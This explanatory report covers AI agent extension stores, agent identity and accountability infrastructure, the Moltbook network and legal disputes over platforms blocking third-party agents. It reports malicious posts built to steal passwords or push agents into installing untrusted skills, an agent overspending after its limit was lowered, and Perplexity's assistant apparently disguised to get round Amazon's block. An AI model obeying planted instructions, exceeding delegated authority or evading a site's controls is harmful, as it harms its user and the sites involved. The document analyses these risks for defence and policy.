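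OpenAI later opened the GPT Store for customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Its policy banned GPTs made for romantic companionship, but according to *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), a search for "girlfriend" still returned several. A reviewer could have spotted these without technical skill, so the failure was one of enforcement.

The largest of these studies, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, the connections through which GPTs used outside services. The researchers used a language model to classify the data each Action collected and compare it with the developer's privacy policy. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited then and still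 prohibits.

The studies are good evidence that OpenAI did not reliably enforce its published rules, but they don't measure how much malware got through. An Action that collects a password isn't necessarily stealing it, and an omission from a privacy policy may be carelessness. The studies also predate OpenAI's current directory, which has daily scans and compulsory test cases. They would have to be repeated on the current plugins to show whether those changes worked.

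### Phones and browsers

Phone app stores have reviewed software for much longer. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) used a security company's records from 12 million Android devices in the summer of 2019 to count unwanted apps, meaning malware and nuisances such as aggressive adware. Google Play supplied 87% of all installs and 67% of the unwanted ones, while alternative stores supplied 5.7% of all installs but more than 10% of the unwanted ones. An install from an alternative store was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Play. Downloads from websites were rare but even more likely to be unwanted.

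Review is probably part of the reason, but people who use alternative stores may also look for riskier kinds of app, such as pirated games. In the same figures, most unwanted apps reached people through the official store, because most people get their apps there.

Google reported a much larger difference in August 2025, when it announced new rules for Android developers. It said it had found over 50 times more malware from sources on the internet than on Play. Google has an interest in this claim because it owns Play, and it also decides what to count as malware. The figure also compares Play with a different set of sources from the alternative stores in the 2019 data.

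Browser extensions are a closer match for agent extensions, since they can read what the user reads and act on sites where the user is logged in. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found that extensions containing malware had stayed in Google's store for 380 days on average. Some may have been harmless until an update made them malicious, but even allowing for that, a year is a very long time for a reviewed store to offer malware.

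An attack on the security company Cyberhaven shows how a malicious update can get past both identity checks and review. In December 2024 an attacker tricked a Cyberhaven employee into granting access to the company's Chrome Web Store account, then uploaded a version of its extension that stole login sessions. This version passed Google's review. The extension had about 400,000 users, and browsers install such updates automatically. Cyberhaven noticed and removed the malicious version about a day after its release.

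### Android's developer verification

Google's new rules for Android fall between an open system and a curated store. Developers must tell Google who they are and register their apps, even if they distribute them outside Play, but they don't need Google's approval for what the apps do, as they would in a curated store. Forsythe (2026) writes in *Android developer verification* that Google wants to stop malicious developers from "hiding behind anonymity". A criminal whose app Google blocks would need a new identity to come back, not just a new email address.

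The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026. Google (2025) had intended them to cover every app installed on a certified Android device in those countries by then, but *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that so far they apply only at participating stores. The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will extend to all other sources over several months.

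Under Google's *Android developer verification*, people can still install unregistered apps from a computer with ADB, a tool for programmers, or through what Google calls the advanced flow. Simons (2026) lists the steps of the advanced flow in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The user finds a setting in the developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The user can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The wait is aimed at scammers who talk a victim through an installation over the phone, since they would have to keep up the deception for a day. For expert users, it adds a one-day delay per device.

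The campaign Keep Android Open objects in principle to requiring developers to pay Google, accept its terms and hand over government identification. It also says the change "irrevocably blocks" people from running the software they choose, but that is false as long as the advanced flow exists. Google has partly answered the complaint about fees and identification by offering students and hobbyists free accounts that require no government ID. But these accounts cover at most 50 devices, so a volunteer whose app becomes popular still has to register in full.

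The privacy objection is stronger. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) argues that collecting legal names endangers developers. Someone who writes an app for dissidents has good reasons to stay anonymous, and a limit of 50 devices would make the app nearly useless. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also worries about competition, pointing out that Google announced the scheme while fighting a court order to stop punishing developers who use rival stores. According to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*, the letter's signatories, including the Tor Project and the open-source app catalogue F-Droid, want Google to drop compulsory registration for apps distributed outside its store.

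Google replies that, by its own figures, registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installs. That percentage counts installs rather than developers, so a thousand small apps with a few hundred users each would hardly affect it, although their developers are the most likely to find registration a burden.

The scheme has run for only two months in four countries, which is too little to tell whether it reduces malware. A similar scheme might help an agent registry, because a few prolific accounts published most of the malicious skills that researchers collected. If those people had needed a verified identity for each new account, bans would have been harder to evade. Verification would not have prevented the Cyberhaven attack, because the attacker used a genuine account. An agent registry would also need a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Otherwise, an agent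 under an attacker's influence could enable unverified skills without its owner's approval.

### A simple model of harmful installs

Review reduces the number of harmful extensions that a store lists. The number of people affected also depends on how popular those extensions are and how long they stay available. A simple model multiplies the three:

harmful installs = harmful listings × installs per listing per day × days until removal

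The table compares two imaginary stores. All its numbers are invented.

| | Store with review and slow removal | Store without review and with fast removal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful listings | 10 | 40 |
| Installs per listing per day | 50 | 50 |
| Days until removal | 20 | 2 |
| Harmful installs | 10,000 | 4,000 |

The store with review lists a quarter as many harmful extensions as the other store but has two and a half times as many harmful installs. To match the other store's total, it would have to remove harmful extensions within eight days. If removal took 380 days, the average for malware in the Chrome study, it would have 190,000 harmful installs.

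A store gets the best result by reviewing extensions before publication and quickly removing bad ones afterward. Outsiders can help with removal if they can inspect what the store offers, as Koi did on ClawHub. Anthropic requires a plugin's repository to be public before the plugin goes live, so researchers can examine those files too, but they can't inspect the code on a connector developer's server.

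The model counts only new installs, so it would miss nearly all the harm in a case like Cyberhaven's, where an update reached people who already had the extension. It also counts every install as equally harmful, although a skill that steals a cryptocurrency wallet does more damage than one that inserts a paid link. It leaves out extensions that nobody ever identifies as harmful, honest developers whom a strict store turns away, and users who go to riskier sources as a result.

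Installs are also spread much less evenly than in the example, where every listing gets 50 a day. Anthropic shows more than a million installs for each of its two most popular plugins. An attacker who took over one of them could reach far more people than all 50 harmful listings combined.

To replace the invented numbers, a store would have to publish, for each extension it removed, when the extension became harmful, when the store removed it and how many people installed or updated it in between. Much of this information already exists. Anthropic shows plugin developers daily figures for installs and active accounts, and the share of accounts on each version. Stores could also publish how many harmful submissions they reject, which would help outsiders judge what review achieves. Undetected harmful extensions are harder to count, but a store could estimate their number by having independent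 experts examine a random sample of its listings.

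## Identifying agents and tracing harm without a central gatekeeper

Google can make Android developers identify themselves because it controls which apps certified Android devices accept. Nobody has that kind of control over AI agents on the open web. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can send it to shops, forums and booking sites, and the sites' operators may not know whose agent it is, or even that it is an agent.

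Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems with three functions. Attribution links an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. Interaction systems shape how agents deal with websites and each other, for example by giving agents a separate way into a site that its owner can close in an emergency. Response systems detect harm and, where possible, undo it. Different organisations could run different parts, so the systems don't need a single owner, but an agent's identity is useful only if others recognise it.

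### One purchase

Suppose Maria asks her self-hosted agent to buy two theatre tickets. The agent's software digitally signs a request with a secret key and sends it to the theatre's website. The request includes a web address where the theatre can fetch the matching public key and use it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the theatre knows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key, but not whether to trust them.

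The agent therefore also presents a credential, a signed statement from an organisation that knows Maria. Here, her bank states that the agent acts for one of its customers and may spend up to $80 before Friday. The theatre checks that the bank's signature is valid and that the bank has not withdrawn the credential.

The theatre also has to decide whether to trust the issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

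Before the sale, the agent and the theatre's system each restate the seats, date and price in a fixed format, so that they can catch misunderstandings before anyone pays. Both sides then log the sale and sign their records. A signature commits the signer to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that version is true.

Suppose the agent malfunctions and reserves 40 seats it never pays for, so the theatre turns customers away. The theatre doesn't know Maria's name, but it can use its log to trace the agent to her bank. The bank can pass on the complaint, withdraw the credential or, if a court orders it, name her, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Whether Maria owes the theatre anything depends on the law.

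If the agent instead buys tickets for the wrong night, a cooling-off period would let Maria cancel, but the theatre couldn't be sure that a sale was final. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who can easily undo mistakes may supervise their agents less.

### Which pieces exist

Some web agents already sign their requests. According to the guide *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signing, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel can check the signatures for websites that use their services. Cloudflare says the makers of Goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, also back the scheme.

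*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the latest version of the scheme, a September draft that may still change. A valid signature lets a site recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether its user authorised the request. If someone steals the secret key, the owner can take down the matching public key, but sites may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public key.

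Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that in Cloudflare's version, Cloudflare decides which agents to trust. The draft standard doesn't require this, since any site can check signatures itself, but small sites may well leave the decision to Cloudflare.

People already give programs limited permissions through OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The program receives a token for one service instead of the user's password. But an OAuth token can't link an agent's actions on different services, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it.

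Withdrawing a permission works only if someone checks for the change. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, gives the example of an agent authorised to spend up to $20,000 for a buyer. The buyer lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to pay more than that. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, has set up a working group on agents' authority to act for people. The group's chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

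Among the ways to identify agents, payment credentials are the furthest along. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. It lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems at around the same time.

Google has donated its Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance. Version 0.2 lets an agent pay while its user is away, following instructions the user approved earlier, such as to buy tickets the moment they go on sale. A related standard from Google and Mastercard keeps a tamper-proof log of what the user authorised. The companies' announcements show that the systems exist but not how many people use them.

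Reputation systems are much less developed. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that would rate agents on accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues think a reputation system for agents would have to resist fake identities. They think it would also have to encourage people to report bad experiences, because language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise feedback. They found no system in use that did either.

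Incident reports are especially important for agents that run on their users' own computers, where no provider can watch them. The people and companies that deal with such an agent may be the only ones who notice harm. When Chan and colleagues wrote, existing schemes were designed to take reports only from humans, and governments and companies were not committed to acting on those reports. Companies sometimes warn each other, as when OpenAI told Anthropic about the fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

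The bank's credential is the most speculative part of Maria's purchase. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it runs, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, although the technical standards are ready. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. They found no organisation with both the funding and the standing to issue credentials for agents. Until such an issuer exists, sites that demand identification will probably favour agents from large companies.

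### Anonymous agents and false identities

Each of these pieces has gaps when an agent hides its identity or when one person creates many identities.

| Piece | An agent refuses to identify itself | One person creates many identities |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Nothing forces it to sign, but a site may block it or slow it down | Each new web address looks like a new agent |
| Delegated permissions | The service denies access, unless the agent logs in with its user's password | Only the service's own account checks limit this |
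| Payment credentials | It can't pay as an agent, but may be able to use a card at the ordinary checkout | All of them lead to the same cardholder, unless the cards are stolen |
| Reputation | It has no record, so cautious shops may turn it away | They can praise each other, and the owner can drop any with a bad record |
| Incident reports | Victims can report what happened but not whose agent did it | The owner can file false reports under many names |

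The main penalty for anonymity is that others may refuse to deal with the agent. But a site can't sensibly block every unsigned request, because most web traffic, including traffic from people's browsers, is unsigned. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is an agent or has something to hide.

Chan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for identifying themselves, for example by letting them make more requests per minute if they use an interface meant for agents. This should appeal to honest users who want their agents to work quickly, but it will do little to stop thieves, whose agents can pose as people using ordinary browsers.

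In a Sybil attack, someone creates many identities to gain influence or escape blame. These attacks predate agents, but agents make the identities easier to run. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it.

One remedy in the Australian study is proof of personhood, which gives each person at most one basic credential and links all their agents to it. A reputation system could then count praise from one person's 50 agents as a single opinion, and that person could still use all 50 to compare prices. Existing checks of this kind usually rely on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards, and are hard to extend to everyone. People could also rent out their credentials.

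### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network where OpenClaw agents post, illustrates what happens when identity checks are weak. Soon after it opened on 28 January 2026, agents there appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million agents had only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents automatically, and people could post as agents because Moltbook had no way to tell the difference. The database also exposed the tokens that agents used to prove their identity. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, an attacker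 with a token could have edited an agent's posts or added malicious instructions to them.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents' own behaviour from human prompting by studying when they posted. OpenClaw agents normally wake up on a schedule to check Moltbook, every four hours or more, while people prompt them at odd times. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posts were:

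irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral topics, and none had started with a clearly autonomous account.

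Li's figures are a reason to doubt the headlines about conscious agents, but they don't establish who wrote any particular post. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and 82% of accounts posted too rarely to classify. An unreliable computer can make an agent post at irregular times, and a person can schedule posts at regular intervals.

Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular accounts returned first. But owners had to reconnect every agent by hand, so an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention.

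Moltbook could also influence an agent's behaviour. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents' behaviour changed overnight when the site changed the strict limits in its instructions to them, though they mostly ignored its softer advice. An agent's post might therefore reflect its owner, its model or the site's instructions, and readers had no reliable way to tell which.

A few people could dominate Moltbook by using multiple accounts or automated posts. Li found that four accounts posting in a coordinated pattern at first wrote about 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Moltbook required agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but people could solve it by hand or have a language model do it.

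10a Labs also classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts, or about 1.5%, as malicious. Some were attempts to steal passwords or get agents to install untrusted skills. 10a Labs points out that these posts are dangerous whether a person or an agent wrote them. A victim who wants redress needs to know who is responsible for the account, and proof that an AI wrote the post wouldn't show who that is.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which a Meta executive praised Moltbook as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". That description overstates what Wiz found. Even if Meta makes the description accurate, one large company will own the registry, which an open identity system is supposed to avoid.

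### Privacy

Identification can make honest users easy to track. If Maria publishes her agent's public key at her own web address, every site the agent visits receives that address, and the site operators can combine their records. Replacing the key doesn't help, because the address stays the same.

Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and suggest using the name of a role, company or automated service instead. Many users of the same agent software could share one address, which would make it harder to identify any one of them. But a site that blocked the address because of one abusive user would also block everyone else who shared it.

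Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Identity records could also help attackers. Someone who learned which websites Maria's agent often visits could plant a prompt injection on one of them.

Credentials that prove a fact without naming the person are a partial answer. In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which prove only that the holder is a real person. An issuer checks Maria once, and her software can then show the theatre that she has a valid credential without revealing her name. She would keep the same pseudonym on every visit to the theatre's site but have a different one elsewhere, so the theatre could limit sales to two tickets per person and other sites couldn't use the pseudonym to track her.

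The theatre that lost 40 sales could ban Maria's pseudonym but couldn't bill her for the loss. Billing her would require an organisation that knows her name and reveals it under agreed conditions, as the bank does in the example. This helps victims, but it also creates a store of names that thieves can steal and governments can demand. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and when. The requirement could reasonably depend on the stakes, with proof of personhood for a forum or a ticket limit and a traceable name for large payments.

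### Restricted agents or overlapping authorities

The Australian study describes two ways for an organisation to run agents on the open web, where they encounter strangers' agents. The Gradient Institute wrote the study for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026, but it is not government policy.

An organisation can restrict its agent so tightly that it can do little harm, whoever it deals with. The theatre's agent might be allowed to answer questions and offer seats but not issue refunds. The study's examples include an agent that helps customers of the hardware chain Bunnings choose products. An agent like this can serve anonymous customers because they don't need to be trusted, but it can't handle tasks its designers didn't plan for.

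A general-purpose agent could instead operate under several independent authorities, an arrangement the study calls polycentric governance. In Maria's case, the authorities might be her bank, a reputation service and a registry that checks tools. No single company would decide whether her agent could use the web. The agent would join by adopting the authorities' standards. It could then look for other agents that had done the same and verify their claims.

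But joining is voluntary, so the authorities can't discipline agents that don't join. Attackers can also target the authorities. A malicious tool in a shared registry could reach agents at dozens of unconnected organisations, and no single operator could stop an attack that spread across several registries and marketplaces.

Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for this approach as largely immature. They advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, because an attacker can behave well until the stakes are high. Some of the dangers they describe are theoretical, such as agents gaining control of the registries that vouch for them.

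Overlapping authorities suit an open ecosystem better, because a tightly restricted agent would lose the broad access that draws people to OpenClaw. But the study doesn't analyse dealings between two personal agents with no organisation on either side, where redress may be hardest. For now, OpenClaw users can apply least privilege to purchases too, without depending on anyone else to adopt a standard. They can let an agent search and compare freely but limit what it can spend or agree to.

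## When companies shut out agents that users control

The owner of an agent can limit what it spends or agrees to, but can't make anyone deal with it. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta all restricted agents or assistants that other people had made. They cited security, cost or the interests of their customers. All four have their own AI products, so a restriction may protect the public, the company's sales or both.

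### Agents that work for a platform

A platform is a company that stands between people and the products, services or content they want, as Amazon does for shopping and Google for search. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that unless someone intervenes, platforms will control most agents because they already have the users, data and money. In their terms, a "platform agent" serves its owner's business, while an "agent advocate" acts only for its user, as a lawyer acts for a client.

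They expect platform agents to make surveillance more harmful. Targeted advertising today relies on statistical guesses about large numbers of people, and most people ignore most of it. An agent that handles someone's mail, calendar and shopping would hold about as much information about that person as a close friend does, and the company behind it could use that information to influence what they buy. A user who lets the agent compare products also has fewer chances to notice that it favours the company's own brands or the sellers who pay for advertising.

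Lock-in would also get worse. After a few years, an agent has learned many preferences that its user never wrote down, and a new agent would have to learn them again. A platform can make switching even harder by designing its services to work best with its own agent.

Kapoor and colleagues propose three remedies, one of which is public access to models and computing power. An agent built on a closed model depends on the goodwill of the model's owner, who may decide to compete with it. They therefore want democratic governments to fund models that no platform owns. They want governments to fund affordable computing too, because they expect most people won't be able to run a good enough model at home for some time.

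They also want open standards for interoperability and safety, including credentials that link an agent to someone accountable and shared protocols that let agents from different makers communicate. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion and help people get redress, much as payment networks do for card purchases.

A third proposed remedy is market regulation. Competition authorities could forbid platforms to block agents from the pages that human customers use, and perhaps require them to offer authorised agents a direct connection. Governments could also apply existing data portability rules to agents, so that users can take their data to another provider.

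The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agent advocates, with suitable safety rules, would be "a pareto improvement", meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. Kapoor and colleagues accept that loyal agents don't address malicious use and might embolden criminals. A thief could have a loyal agent too, and the thief's victims would lose. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that starts by serving users may later stop. Still, their worry about platforms doesn't depend on agent advocates being harmless.

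### The platforms' reply

Platforms answer that they have to protect their systems and customers from other people's agents. In August 2026 Amazon told an appeals court that website owners must be able to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). Amazon argued that owners are best placed to guard against both accidental and deliberate harm by such agents. A shop that can't refuse agents may have to deal with the consequences when one orders the wrong item or leaks a password.

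Fraud and server load are more ordinary concerns. Advertisers don't want to pay for ads that only a program has loaded, so Amazon has to filter out AI-generated traffic before it charges them, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* (2026). An agent can also send requests day and night, which costs the company more to answer than a person's occasional visits.

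These arguments are plausible, but a company that only wanted to keep out a competitor could make them too. It helps to ask whether the company applies the rule to its own agent and whether a narrower rule would have prevented the harm.

### OpenClaw and AI subscriptions

Model providers usually sell access in two ways. Developers pay for each request through the API, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for use up to a limit. Many OpenClaw users connected their agents through a subscription because it was much cheaper than using the API.

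A fixed price works only if most subscribers use less than they pay for. Suppose a hypothetical plan costs $100 a month, a typical subscriber uses $50 of computing and someone with a busy agent uses $300. If one subscriber in ten has such an agent, the average cost is $75 and the plan makes money. If three in ten do, the average is $125 and it loses money. This is why a provider might restrict agents when they become popular.

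OpenClaw users had been signing in through Antigravity, Google's AI coding platform, to get Gemini models at a subsidised price. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026) reports that Google suspended many of them in February 2026 for breaking its terms, and that Google said the extra load had made the service worse.

The penalty was harsh. In a thread on Google's developer forum called *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a customer who paid $249 a month described three days without access or a reply from support, and asked why Google hadn't simply blocked the connection to OpenClaw. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* adds that several people reported losing access to their Google accounts, which for many would include their email.

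Google later announced in the forum thread that it was automatically restoring all the affected accounts. It kept the ban on using an Antigravity login with other companies' tools, but promised clear steps for getting an account back, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Google had a real problem with server load, but suspending accounts was a poor way to solve it, because rejecting OpenClaw's requests and warning users would have reduced the load just as well.

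On 4 April, Anthropic stopped covering use through OpenClaw in Claude's Pro and Max subscriptions, and subscribers who wanted to continue had to pay for "extra usage". The Next Web (2026) reports that this could raise a user's costs by up to 50 times, and that Anthropic planned to extend the limit to all third-party agent software within weeks. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic said these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems".

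Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He isn't a neutral critic, because he had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, less than two months earlier. Anthropic also didn't shut OpenClaw out, since users could still reach Claude through it at the higher price. The installer for OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, still checked for Claude subscriptions.

However, the rule depends on whose software sends the requests, not how many it sends. Someone who asks OpenClaw one question a day pays extra, while someone who uses Claude Code heavily pays nothing extra until they reach their plan's limit. Anthropic may be able to run its own software more cheaply, which would justify part of the difference. A lower limit on automated use, applied to all software, would have dealt with the strain without favouring Anthropic's products. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the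 OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* notes that Anthropic's documentation also bars other developers from offering a Claude subscription login in their products without its approval. This lets Anthropic decide which competing products can use its cheapest access.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet did neither, so Amazon couldn't distinguish it from a logged-in human customer.

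In Amazon's account, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025), Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon says it contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October. It sued in November. Perplexity called the legal threat "bullying" and an attack on user choice, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

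In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction against Comet under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of these pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions that the assistant carries out in the browser.

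The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so it is the user who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. It covers access under the hacking laws and leaves open claims based on contracts and other grounds.

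Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which the court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a lot, because the ruling depended on what those servers do.

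Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which they said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports requiring shopping agents to operate openly, but it is a less convincing reason to let Amazon refuse them, because a shopping agent places an order for someone who is already Amazon's customer.

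The table lists Amazon's main objections to the two agents, with a narrower rule that might meet each one.

| Amazon's objection | Whom it mainly protects | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't identify itself | Amazon and its customers | Require identification, for example with signed requests |
| Muse appears to store customers' login details, which Meta says it can't see | Customers | Offer agents a separate login with limited permissions |
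| Muse takes data from customers' accounts | Customers | Let customers choose what an agent may read |
| Agents' page views distort advertising figures | Advertisers | Leave identified agents out of the count |
| Agents bypass Amazon's personalised pages | Mostly Amazon | None, if the customer has chosen to shop this way |

Most of the objections concern real risks, and the demand for identification is reasonable. But under the terms that Cooley describes, an agent that identifies itself still can't enter a customer's account to buy anything, which is a reason to disguise it. Amazon could instead let identified agents check out, and block only those that misbehave. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, so it seems to be moving the other way.

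Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The objection about personalised pages gives this argument some support. Mozilla and the open-model research group EleutherAI also backed Perplexity on appeal, in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). But if Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity responded to a block by disguising its agent, which makes it harder for any shop to tell honest agents from criminal ones.

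Neither Comet nor Muse is an agent advocate in Kapoor and colleagues' sense. Comet sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity, and Muse belongs to one of the world's largest platforms. If Amazon loses, shoppers will have more agents to choose from, but other companies will still control many of them.

The ruling may help self-hosted agents more. An OpenClaw agent that uses a browser on its owner's computer fits the court's description of user access at least as well as Comet does. WSGR Data Advisor similarly advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. However, the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users, so Amazon might close the owner's account.

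In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer to whether websites should be able to enforce their conditions of access. People may face legal trouble for visiting a site in a way its owner dislikes if websites can enforce any condition they like, but websites lose a defence against hostile traffic if they can't enforce conditions. Goldman expects site owners to claim more power than they need, which is a good reason to make them specify the harm.

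### Meta's rules for WhatsApp

WhatsApp lets businesses exchange messages with their customers, and AI companies had used this service to offer their assistants inside the app. In 2025 Meta changed the service's terms, and European regulators feared the change would shut out rival assistants and leave users with only Meta's own.

Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the European Commission, said the fee was too high for them to stay in business. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it completed its investigation. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* that Meta had five working days to comply and could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue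 if it didn't.

The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. Ribera acted early because competitors might leave the market before a normal investigation finished.

Meta said it would appeal the order, calling it "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other large companies use a paid product for free while European businesses pay for it. That complaint is weakened because the order does not appear to give AI companies a new privilege. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarises the Commission's full decision, describes the order as restoring the conditions that applied before the ban, including free service messages.

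Meta had also argued that technical pressures justified excluding the assistants, but the Commission rejected this. If rival assistants did overload WhatsApp, Meta could limit how many messages each business sends, whether or not an AI wrote them. Of all these disputes, this is the clearest case of a restriction on competition, because Meta's original rule excluded a type of product that competes with its own, whether or not a particular assistant had done anything wrong.

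The order is also close to the market regulation that Kapoor and colleagues want. It helps companies that offer assistants to the public, but it may do nothing for someone who connects a personal agent to WhatsApp. It also doesn't ensure that rival assistants act in their users' interests. ChatGPT on WhatsApp would give people an alternative to Meta's assistant, but OpenAI would still control it.

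### Depending on a hosted service

A user of a self-hosted agent may control the software, the notes and the computer, yet lose the agent's abilities overnight because someone else owns the model. A price increase is the mildest form of this problem. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, a heavy user says that after Anthropic's email in April, an assistant used daily for coding, document reviews and file organisation would cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, which the user found unacceptable.

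Users can choose whether to pay a higher price, but they may have no time to prepare when a provider changes its rules and enforces them by suspending accounts, as Google did. Providers and customers may also interpret the terms differently. One participant in the Google forum thread argued that nothing in the terms explicitly banned the connection, and compared OpenClaw to a third-party program for reading Gmail. Google evidently disagreed, and it had the power to suspend the accounts.

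Governments can also cut off access, as the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Someone who uses an agent as a personal assistant can probably manage with a weaker model for three weeks, but a small business that has let an agent take over its customer service may find this much harder.

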